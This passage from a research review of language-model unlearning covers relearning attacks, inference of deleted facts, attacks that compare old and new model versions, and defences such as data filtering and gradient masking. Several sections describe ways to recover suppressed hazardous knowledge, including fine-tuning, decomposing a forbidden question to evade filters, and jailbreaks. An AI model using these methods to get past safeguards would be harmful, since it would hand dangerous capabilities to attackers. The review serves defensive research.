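The proposed remedy, *minor component unlearning* (MCU), subtracts the dominant components and the average activation before it computes the unlearning loss, so the loss must act along the minor components. MCU can be combined with *collapse of irrelevant representations* (CIR), a 2025 method by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang that removes the common directions from each update to the weights. Xiao and colleagues tested both on top of RMU and of *MLP Breaking*, a loss that pushes the output of the layers' fact-storing parts away from its original direction. They used Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on 80 per cent of the facts and tests it on the rest. The table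 gives accuracy in per cent before and after retraining. Guessing would score about 25.

| Method | Computer security | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
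| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

RMU does badly here too. Retraining restored about 90 per cent of the accuracy that RMU had removed in computer security, 62 per cent in biology and 88 per cent for dates. When all three newer techniques were used together, it restored 18, 9 and 12 per cent, and the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge hardly changed (64.7 after unlearning computer security, compared with 65.1 originally). The final scores are close to those expected from a model that never had the facts. Against this attack, the combination is a large improvement on the methods of 2024.

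Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to plain RMU lowers the computer security score after retraining only from 54.6 to 53.9. When Xiao and colleagues add MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR, the amount regained in computer security falls from 17 points to under 6, but about half of that difference is because the model with MCU starts from a higher score. Without MCU, the starting score is 20.2, which is below what guessing would give. That may be chance, or the model may still be using some trace of the right answer to avoid it.

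A comparison by Xiao and colleagues does support the explanation. They removed the same number of directions each time but chose them differently. In computer security, accuracy after retraining was 31.6 per cent when they removed the dominant directions, 36.9 when they removed middling ones and 37.6 when they removed random ones. But the results also depend on the details of the method. In biology, leaving out the separate treatment of the average activation raised the score after retraining to 35.4, a worse result than CIR without MCU. Removing only two directions raised it to 36.7.

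### How far the defences hold

A new defence is usually tested against the attacks its designers thought of. RepNoise, a method from 2024, adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning has less to build on. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model supplied by RepNoise's designers, trying a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and reached accuracy as high as they did by fine-tuning the original model. Xiao and colleagues tested MCU on two more families of models, and it again reduced how much knowledge the models regained. But they caution that people may trust unlearning too much, because tests like theirs don't cover every way of recovering knowledge.

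A more basic limit is that these tests cover only facts. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from WMDP because their method needs facts that are independent of one another, and they say it can't evaluate whether a capability such as coding has been unlearned. Xiao and colleagues used the same reduced set. They say that minor components reflect what is particular to each text, which makes those components a good target for removing a date or a name. A capability reflects what many texts have in common, so it may depend more on the dominant components, where retraining reverses changes most easily. A defence that works well on isolated facts could therefore be much less effective at removing a skill.

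Evidence on behaviour that spans many inputs is so far mixed at best. SARE held up well on one of the two models it was tested on. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (September 2026) removed deceptive behaviour from open-weight models, then tried to restore it by ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples. It concludes that current methods are shallow. Shankar and colleagues likewise find that no family of methods they review makes a model equivalent to one trained without the forget set.

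Because of these results, some developers prefer to control what a model learns in the first place, by filtering its training data or by training a new model on the outputs of one that has undergone unlearning.

### The likeness to hidden cells

A reader can recover a hidden cell in a table because the agency still publishes totals that depend on it. A skill or fact can survive unlearning for a similar reason, because the weights still hold structure that it shares with other material. The nearest parallel is a small experiment in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), the first version of Hu and colleagues' paper. The researchers built a forget set from common men's names and repeated the pair "Anthony Mark" in it. After unlearning, fine-tuning on one name could bring back the other. This was easier the more often the two had appeared together. The link between the names helped to recover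 the missing one, somewhat as a row total helps to recover a hidden cell.

The analogy with tables is loose. The links in a table are exact equations, so an auditor can calculate the range of values a hidden cell could have, but nobody has such equations for a model's weights. Retraining can show that knowledge is still there, but can't prove that it is gone. Deeb and Roger note that their test could miss facts hidden separately in different layers of a model.

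An agency also knows exactly which cells it has hidden. Researchers have tried to find the weights that hold particular knowledge and change only those, but the *SoK* survey by Ren and colleagues describes evidence that casts doubt on whether finding them is what makes unlearning succeed. A hidden cell's value is missing from the printed table, so the reader has to deduce it, whereas an unlearned model's weights may still contain the fact, along with a learned tendency not to use it. Retraining would then remove that tendency, and nobody would have to deduce the fact.

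An agency that strengthens protection through complementary suppression loses useful figures, but an audit can confirm the added protection. Damaging a model's other knowledge doesn't reliably provide comparable protection. When Deeb and Roger dropped the retain term, which helps preserve that other knowledge, retraining could often still recover the forgotten facts. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, using RMU to remove knowledge of computer security lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12 points, yet retraining brought its accuracy on computer security back to within 3 points of the original.

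## Inferring deleted knowledge from what was kept or released before

Suppose a developer deletes a fact perfectly, by training a new model without any documents that state it. There would then be nothing left in the weights for relearning tests to restore. Someone could still recover the fact if the model's other knowledge implies it, or if an older version is available for comparison. Official tables have both weaknesses, because readers can work out a blank cell from the totals around it and can subtract one release from another.

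### Facts that imply other facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model that has lost this fact may still know that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband. Anyone who gets both facts from the model can conclude that Wyatt is her child. (The rule ignores stepchildren.)

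The researchers call a fact *deeply unlearned* only if nobody can deduce it from what remains. Let *K* be the facts the model knew, *U* the facts it has lost, and *R* a set of rules of inference. If Ω(*K* ∖ *U*, *R*) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them, the target *k* is deeply unlearned when

*k* ∉ Ω(*K* ∖ *U*, *R*).

Researchers taught four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, 700 facts about 100 invented people, then tried to remove one family relationship at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the relationship itself with little damage, but preventing its deduction from the remaining facts could require removing more than ten others. On average, no method removed 80 per cent of a set of facts whose removal would prevent the deduction while keeping 80 per cent of everything else. That target was lenient, because the relationship can still be deduced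 until every fact in at least one such set is gone.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to block deduction while removing as little as possible, using larger models and the characters of the Harry Potter novels. Suppose the fact to be forgotten is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. A model can deduce this from knowing that Arthur is the father of both, or that Molly is the mother of both. Each path needs two facts, so it is enough to remove one fact from each. The method searches for such paths and weights each fact by the model's confidence in it. It then finds the *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every path. In complementary suppression, an agency likewise tries to protect a sensitive cell while hiding as little else as possible.

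The table shows results for negative preference optimization with a retain term. The forgetting score is 0 for the original model and 1 when every path has lost a link. The other figure is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model still answers as it did before.

| Facts removed | Gemma 4 (31B): forgetting | Gemma 4: nearby facts | Qwen3.5 (27B): forgetting | Qwen3.5: nearby facts |
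|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |

On Gemma, removing all the supporting facts broke nearly every path but changed four in five answers about nearby facts. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage but left much of the support in place. The minimum cut worked much better on Qwen. The score depends on the model's confidence in the supporting facts, so it doesn't directly show whether the model could still infer the target.

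The cut also breaks only the paths that the search finds by questioning the model and decoding its internal activations. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of targets on Qwen from 50 to 200, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 to 0.73, perhaps because the search missed more paths.

Some of the damage from wider deletion is hard to foresee. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that removing knowledge of one person or brand can damage a model's knowledge of others that seem unrelated, because the model's internal representations of them overlap. Someone could exploit this by requesting a legitimate deletion to harm a different target.

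### Piecing together what no document states

In the family example, a person can do the deduction. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) showed that a model can sometimes do it during training, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances from five places with meaningless labels, such as "City 50337", to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance places a city somewhere on a circle, and three are usually enough to locate it. Afterwards, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris. It also consistently beat a baseline on questions about the places' countries and typical foods.

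In other experiments, models estimated a coin's bias after training on individual flips and wrote down the definition of a function after training on its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

Treutlein and colleagues worry that a model could reconstruct a censored fact about, say, a pathogen from hints scattered through its training data. The Paris experiment is an easier case because the model had already learned about Paris under its own name and only had to work out which city the label meant. If a developer deleted a dangerous procedure from the training data, the model would have to use the hints to work out something it had never seen.

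### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A user can also supply deleted knowledge in the prompt. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that knows a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. Its developer deletes all its knowledge of tigers. If a user then describes a big, striped cat, under any name, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to delete "big" or "striped", which would make the model worse at reasoning about zebras. The argument is conceptual, without measurements, but it applies even to a model that never saw a tiger in training.

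How much this matters depends on what the user already has. A user who can paste in complete instructions gains little by getting them back, but one with a technical paper they can't follow could gain a lot from a model that explains it and adapts it to their equipment. A model that can search the web may find the paper on its own. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers, but people who run an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

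### Whether reasoning models rebuild more

A *reasoning model* writes out a chain of thought before it answers, so it has more opportunity to reconstruct deleted knowledge. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for these models as removing the forget set's influence from both the reasoning and the final answer.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models could reconstruct deleted knowledge. They made small open-weight models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They then set programming problems that called for the missing algorithm and let the models run and revise their code. Without hints, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters succeeded in 30.1 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 6.6 per cent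 for a non-reasoning model of the same size and family. When the prompt described the algorithm step by step, the rates rose to 72.5 and 46.6 per cent.

Reasoning may well have helped the models rederive the algorithms, but the comparison doesn't establish this. Before any unlearning, the reasoning model scored 55.2 per cent on a general coding test, compared with 35.1 for the other model. The unlearning may also have left traces of the algorithms in the weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that thinking before answering mainly helps models recall facts they have stored, rather than derive new ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as approximate upper limits on true reinvention.

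Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered without hints, either by these two models or by a third with 12 billion parameters. All three are far smaller than the leading models, so their failures are poor evidence of what a stronger model could rebuild. But algorithms are unusually easy to rediscover because a model can check each attempt by running it, whereas reasoning alone can't supply the result of a laboratory experiment.

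### What harmless answers reveal together

An attacker can also do the combining outside the model. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, used a small model to break a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, put these to a larger model protected by filters, and assemble the replies. They measured what the attacker learned by comparing its confidence in the correct answer before the exchange, *p*₀, with its confidence afterwards, *p*₁:

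leakage = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

An attacker whose confidence rises from 25 to 90 per cent scores about 1.15, using natural logarithms. If the attacker could already answer the question, the score is close to zero. Multiplying by *p*₁ gives little weight to answers that remain improbable. A ninefold rise from 10 to 90 per cent scores 1.98, while a ninefold rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent scores only 0.02.

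The researchers tested this on questions from the WMDP benchmark that a filter had marked as unsafe. In biology, the combined answers leaked 0.95 on average with one attacking model and 0.59 with another. A standard *jailbreak*, which tries to trick the protected model into answering the forbidden question, leaked 0.43 and 0.28. The filters also flagged the harmless-looking questions less often. In chemistry, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance with one of the attacking models.

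The protected model in this experiment still had the knowledge, so the results are about suppression. The same measure would also suit a model that has lost a fact but can still answer questions about the facts that imply it.

The measure would be too strict as a test of privacy, for the same reason as Dalenius's goal. It makes more sense for a dangerous capability, because general knowledge may be what the developer wants to withhold. But Glukhov and colleagues prove that any safeguard which limits this leakage makes the model less useful. One safeguard they designed returns a blank reply at random, with a probability that depends on how much the real answer could reveal, even to people with innocent reasons for asking.

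### Comparing two versions of a simple model

A deletion can itself reveal what was deleted if someone has the model from before and after. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, demonstrate this for linear regression, which predicts an outcome *y* from a list of features **x** as **x**ᵀ**β**. Training chooses the weights **β** that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. At that minimum the weights satisfy

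*C***β**⁺ = Σ **x**ᵢ*y*ᵢ, where *C* = Σ **x**ᵢ**x**ᵢᵀ

and both sums run over all the training records. Now suppose that one person, with features **x** and outcome *y*, asks the developer to delete their record. The developer retrains from scratch, and the new weights satisfy

(*C* − **xx**ᵀ)**β**⁻ = Σ **x**ᵢ*y*ᵢ − **x***y*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

*C*(**β**⁺ − **β**⁻) = (*y* − **x**ᵀ**β**⁻)**x**.

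The bracket on the right is a single unknown number, the new model's error on the deleted person, so the right-hand side is the person's features multiplied by that number. Regression models normally include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone, so the last entry of the vector is the unknown number, and dividing the vector by it gives **x**.

For example, suppose a model predicts salaries, in thousands, from years of experience. Four employees have 0, 2, 4 and 6 years' experience and earn 20, 24, 28 and 42. The best-fitting line has a slope of 3.5 and an intercept of 18. After the last employee's record is deleted, the slope is 2 and the intercept is 20. Subtracting the new values from the old gives (1.5, −2). *C* has rows (56, 12) and (12, 4), and multiplying it by this difference gives (60, 10). Dividing by the second entry, 10, gives (6, 1), so the deleted employee had 6 years'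 experience. The new model predicts a salary of 32 for someone with that experience, which is 10 too low, so the employee earned 42.

An outsider wouldn't normally know *C*, but can estimate it from public data about similar people. The estimate can be wrong by a constant factor, because the division cancels that factor. The attack fails if the new model predicts the deleted person's outcome exactly, because the weights then don't change.

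Bertran and colleagues extended the method to other simple models and reconstructed recognisable pictures that they had deleted from the training data of image classifiers. They retrained fully after each deletion, so imperfect unlearning does not explain the result. In a separate test on a regression that predicted income, a standard attack on one version of the model did little better than guessing whether a given record had been in the training data. The risk came from having the model from both before and after the deletion, as it does when someone subtracts one table from another.

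### Language models before and after a deletion

Nobody can solve such equations for a language model, but an attacker can compare the probabilities that two versions give to the next token. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, score each token by

*p*_new × (*p*_old/*p*_new)^*w*,

with *w* greater than 1. This exaggerates whatever the deleted text had taught the older model. Suppose the older model gives "aspirin" a probability of 0.2 and "ibuprofen" 0.4, while the newer one gives them 0.05 and 0.4. With *w* = 2, "aspirin" scores 0.8 and "ibuprofen" 0.4. The attacker picks "aspirin", although both models prefer "ibuprofen". To avoid nonsense, the attack considers only tokens that the older model finds reasonably likely.

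The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models on several collections of text, then fine-tuned the original pretrained models again with a tenth of the text removed. This is exact unlearning of the fine-tuning data. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted sentence, or the question for TOFU, and tried to produce the rest. The table gives the percentage of texts completed exactly.

| Deleted text | Model | Newer version alone | Older version alone | Both versions |
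|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| BBC news | Llama 2 (7B) | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 (7B) | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Llama 2 (7B) | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |

The newer version alone revealed almost none of the deleted text, so the deletion worked as intended. But releasing it helped an attacker who had kept the older version, more than doubling the success rate in two of the six cases. On invented medical notes, where the attacker might know a patient's name and date of birth, the rate rose from 14 to 21 per cent. The gain was smaller when the older version had trained on the text for longer, because it could already reproduce more of the text on its own.

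These models are small and had recently been fine-tuned on the deleted text. Deleting one document from trillions of tokens of pretraining data would probably leave a smaller difference between the two versions. The attacker also needs token probabilities from both versions, though they may have saved the older version's probabilities from an online service before the deletion.

An attacker who has the older weights usually doesn't need the comparison to get a dangerous capability, because they can use the older model. A company can shut down the old version on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight release, so a later deletion protects only people who choose to switch to the new version.

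### Remedies

One way to disguise a deletion is to make other changes at the same time. In linear regression, deleting many records together turns the right-hand side of the equation into a sum of the records' features, each multiplied by that record's error, which is much harder to separate. This doesn't seem to help much with language models. Wu and colleagues found that the size of the forget set made little difference, presumably because an attacker can use the opening words of a text to identify which deleted text to look for. Adding unrelated documents to the retraining didn't help much either. Even with ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text, which more than doubled the computation needed for training, an attacker comparing the older and retrained models still recovered substantially more than from the older model alone.

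Randomised training is more promising in principle. Wu and colleagues added random noise to each weight update during retraining. With enough noise, comparing the two models was hardly more useful than having the older one alone. But that much noise left the new model barely better on the retained text than before any fine-tuning. Noise in the second training also doesn't reduce what can be learned from the first version alone.

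Bertran and colleagues name differential privacy as a protection against their attack. A developer would have to use it from the start to cover both versions of the model, and the privacy losses from the two releases would add up. Differential privacy would limit what the two versions together reveal about any one record. It wouldn't hide a capability that many records support, and it can't stop anyone from deducing a fact from other facts that the model is supposed to know.

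Deleting the material before the first release leaves no older version to compare. But the developer must know in advance what to delete, so this approach can't deal with a hazard or privacy request that emerges later. The method of deletion also matters. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to refuse questions about the forgotten material. Using the retained data and queries to the model, they identified every forgotten person or thing and reconstructed up to 95 per cent of the forgotten questions. The refusals revealed what the developer wanted to hide, though not necessarily the answers.

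A model that never trained on the material has no such learned refusals to reveal it. Users can still supply the material in a prompt or infer it from what the model did learn, and another developer's model may contain it.

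## Removing a capability by controlling what the model learns

The simplest way to keep a capability out of a model is to remove the text that teaches it from the training data. Developers can also let the model learn from that text but confine what it learns to parameters that they later delete. A third approach is to train a second model on the outputs of a model that has undergone unlearning. A fourth is to organise training so that, if a document is deleted, developers can redo only the part of training it affected.

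### Filtering documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning the biology that WMDP's questions cover. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many to examine closely, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous subjects. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. The rest went to a small classifier, which assessed whether each document dealt with those subjects or merely mentioned, say, a pathogen. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

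They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that the blocklist caught, about 8 per cent of the main dataset, without using the classifier. For a third, they used the classifier only in the last 50 billion tokens, which concentrate on specialist and high-quality text. This reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9 per cent to 5 per cent.

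A model can score 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

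The filtered models also resisted about 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about the hazardous subjects, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. The main alternative was *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the hazardous subjects.

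A filtered model is roughly a reference model, so its recovery cost ratio is close to 1 almost by definition. The total resources needed to retrain it matter more. The attack used less than 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training and took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect suitable text to be the scarcer resource, because WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. But an attacker might get much of that text by running a similar filter over public web data and keeping what it removes. The researchers published their filtering code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

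Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, intended to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract and hard without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

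Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviours. In earlier studies, removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and that a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering appears more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

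### Filtering single tokens

When one paragraph of an article contains unwanted material, a document filter must either discard the whole article or keep the paragraph. Models can learn even from short passages. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some French from phrases quoted in them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens in the training data to try to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. Their filter might catch a mention of food poisoning in an article about indoor farming and leave the rest alone. In one version, the model still reads the filtered tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

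The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the placeholder version was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering by document had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computation. Filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

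In a separate test from the one that produced the factor of 7,000, Rathi and Radford measured how much training it took to recover the capability. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the placeholder version needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that misdirects activations. The version without placeholders needed three times as many as the RMU model, and the document-filtered version one and a half times as many. Document filtering looked far more effective in *Deep Ignorance*. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies covered different subjects, compared filtering with different methods and used different criteria for recovery. Medicine is also a much broader subject than bioweapons, and probably harder to remove by discarding whole documents.

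Before retraining, filtering appears to work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But Rathi and Radford's larger models also needed less retraining to close the gap, as a share of the computation used to train them. This fits the chess experiments, where general skill reduced the training needed to learn a missing skill. A widening gap is therefore poor evidence that filtering gives more protection. Rathi and Radford also worry that the gap could start to shrink in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses.

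Filtering will miss some examples. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and when they added more errors, even small increases made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious. Large models still performed fairly well after this, though it made them somewhat worse at everything.

A model that knows no medicine can still learn to recognise medical questions it should refuse. After the same refusal training, the placeholder version refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

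### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

For each example, training computes a gradient that indicates how to change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced *gradient routing*, which blocks parts of this gradient so that chosen examples change only chosen weights. A developer can add spare neurons to a model, confine the updates from hazardous text to those neurons during training, and then delete them.

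*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version called *selective gradient masking*. It divides the weights into a small set, θ_forget, and the rest, θ_retain. On text from the forget set, the model uses all its weights, but training changes only θ_forget. On clearly harmless text, the method sets θ_forget to zero, so θ_retain has to learn to work without it. Text with an uncertain label trains all the weights in the usual way. After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero permanently.

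This takes more work than filtering and would have little advantage if the labels were perfect, but it helps when some hazardous text is unlabelled. Once θ_forget contains features that help predict text about a subject, the model also uses them on unlabelled text about that subject. This reduces the prediction errors, so the other weights have less to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's activations. Afterwards, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also associated with that position.

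Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes deletion. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted θ_forget, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text. A filter with the same labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. The share that escaped deletion was smaller in larger models, although the largest model in this comparison was tiny.

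They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, and counted the tokens of biology needed to bring it back to the level of an unfiltered model:

| Treatment | Biology tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 |

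The Wikipedia data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and undoing the masking took roughly two thirds as much text. The masked model had also learned more medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered one. But masking slowed general learning by 5 or 6 per cent, and some of the model's resistance to retraining may be due to its being weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less thoroughly trained model that was equally good at general text and whose data had only the biology articles removed. The two looked alike in the later stages of retraining.

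The original form of gradient routing did more damage. Cloud and colleagues directed the training updates from 20 virology-related words to a fixed part of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting that part harmed the model's predictions of general text even more than its predictions of virology text. Brief fine-tuning restored most of the general ability. After further retraining on two virology documents, the loss on virology text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 for general text.

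Roland and colleagues gave each sensitive subject its own module, which a company can switch on for approved customers. If *E*₁ is the main part of a layer and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules, the layer's output for an input *h* is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*),

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. They trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run gave them every combination of the four, whereas filtering needs a new model for each. With a module removed, the model resisted retraining about as well as a filtered one, but the attack used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more text to recover part of the ability, as they would with a filtered model.

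Deleting a module removes only what the model didn't also learn from other text. In a smaller test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed all stories about deadlines from the training data. The resulting model predicted such stories as well as the unfiltered model had after 65 per cent of its training, presumably because most of what a model needs to predict them can be learned from other stories. Deleting a module instead of filtering the data gave almost the same result, 61 per cent.

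### MoME and its guarantee

Gradient routing lets some unlabelled text affect the weights that remain. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) introduces MoME, which blocks every gradient from the forget set. MoME is designed for models that recognise the same person or vehicle in pictures from different cameras. If people withdraw consent, a company must delete their pictures but still wants a model that can recognise people.

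MoME attaches extra parameters to an existing network. For example, some layers multiply a normalised input *x* by a weight γ and add a constant β. MoME gives such a layer two modes:

Full: (γ + γ′)*x* + (β + β′)
Core: γ*x* + β.

Each training step first updates γ and β on the retained pictures, with the extra parameters γ′ and β′ switched off. It then updates γ′ and β′ on all the pictures, including those due for deletion, while γ and β stay fixed. The company releases only the core, which has never received a gradient from a deleted picture.

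The guarantee doesn't cover some other routes by which data can affect a model, such as the running averages that certain layers keep, but Chen and colleagues list and check these. They also ran three attacks that try to tell whether a picture was in the training data, and the core behaved much like a model retrained without the deleted pictures. But the company must know before training whose pictures it will have to delete. If someone whose pictures trained the core asks for deletion later, switching off the extra parameters won't remove the influence of those pictures.

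Even a perfect guarantee of this kind applies only to the data and does not remove the capability. In one of their examples, a model retrained from scratch without any pictures of person 208 still ranked another picture of that person first 96.8 per cent of the time. It had learned from everyone else's pictures how to match people, which is what a company running a camera system wants it to do.

### Training a copy on an unlearned model's outputs

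Lee and colleagues showed that a randomly initialised model trained to match a reference model's outputs relearns Korean at close to the reference model's pace. Developers usually have no reference model, so the researchers tried using a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning instead. Training a student model to match a teacher's output probabilities is a form of *distillation*. A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it is unlikely to acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights after unlearning.

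The students relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. How slowly a student relearned depended on its teacher. In arithmetic, the best teacher scored 80 per cent on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep, and 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division, which it was meant to lose. The RMU teacher scored 62 per cent and 6.8 per cent respectively, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

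Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβ*N*,

where *N* is a set of random weights, α controls how much of the old model to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student starts as a copy of the teacher, and with α and β both 1 it starts from scratch. Distillation continues until the student has regained at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on retained material, or has used all the training text once. Higher values of α made the capability harder to restore but required more distillation. For Korean, resistance grew roughly in proportion to the computation.

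At its strongest, the method was as resistant as perfect filtering, used 60 to 80 per cent as much computation, and needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. However, Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. This adds about a third to the computation if the teacher is the same size as the student. The saving would then be at most about 20 per cent and could disappear, so the small amount of labelling is a more convincing advantage.

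Those models had about 100 million parameters. In a more realistic test, the researchers removed WMDP knowledge from Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, using α = 0.25 and no noise. Distillation again made relearning slower, but it lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this result to the small amount of text they used for distillation, equal to 0.015 per cent of the original training data. That explanation is plausible but untested. Companies already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so they could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost.

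### Exact deletion by shards and replay

Exact deletion aims to produce a true reference model. One method, SISA, splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer can also add each shard's data in slices, save the model after each slice, and restart retraining from the last version trained without the document.

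With 20 shards, deleting one document requires repeating at most a twentieth of the original training. Deleting ten documents chosen at random means retraining about eight of the 20 models on average, and deleting 60 means retraining about 19. Removing a capability that draws on thousands of documents would almost certainly require retraining all 20. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for a language model.

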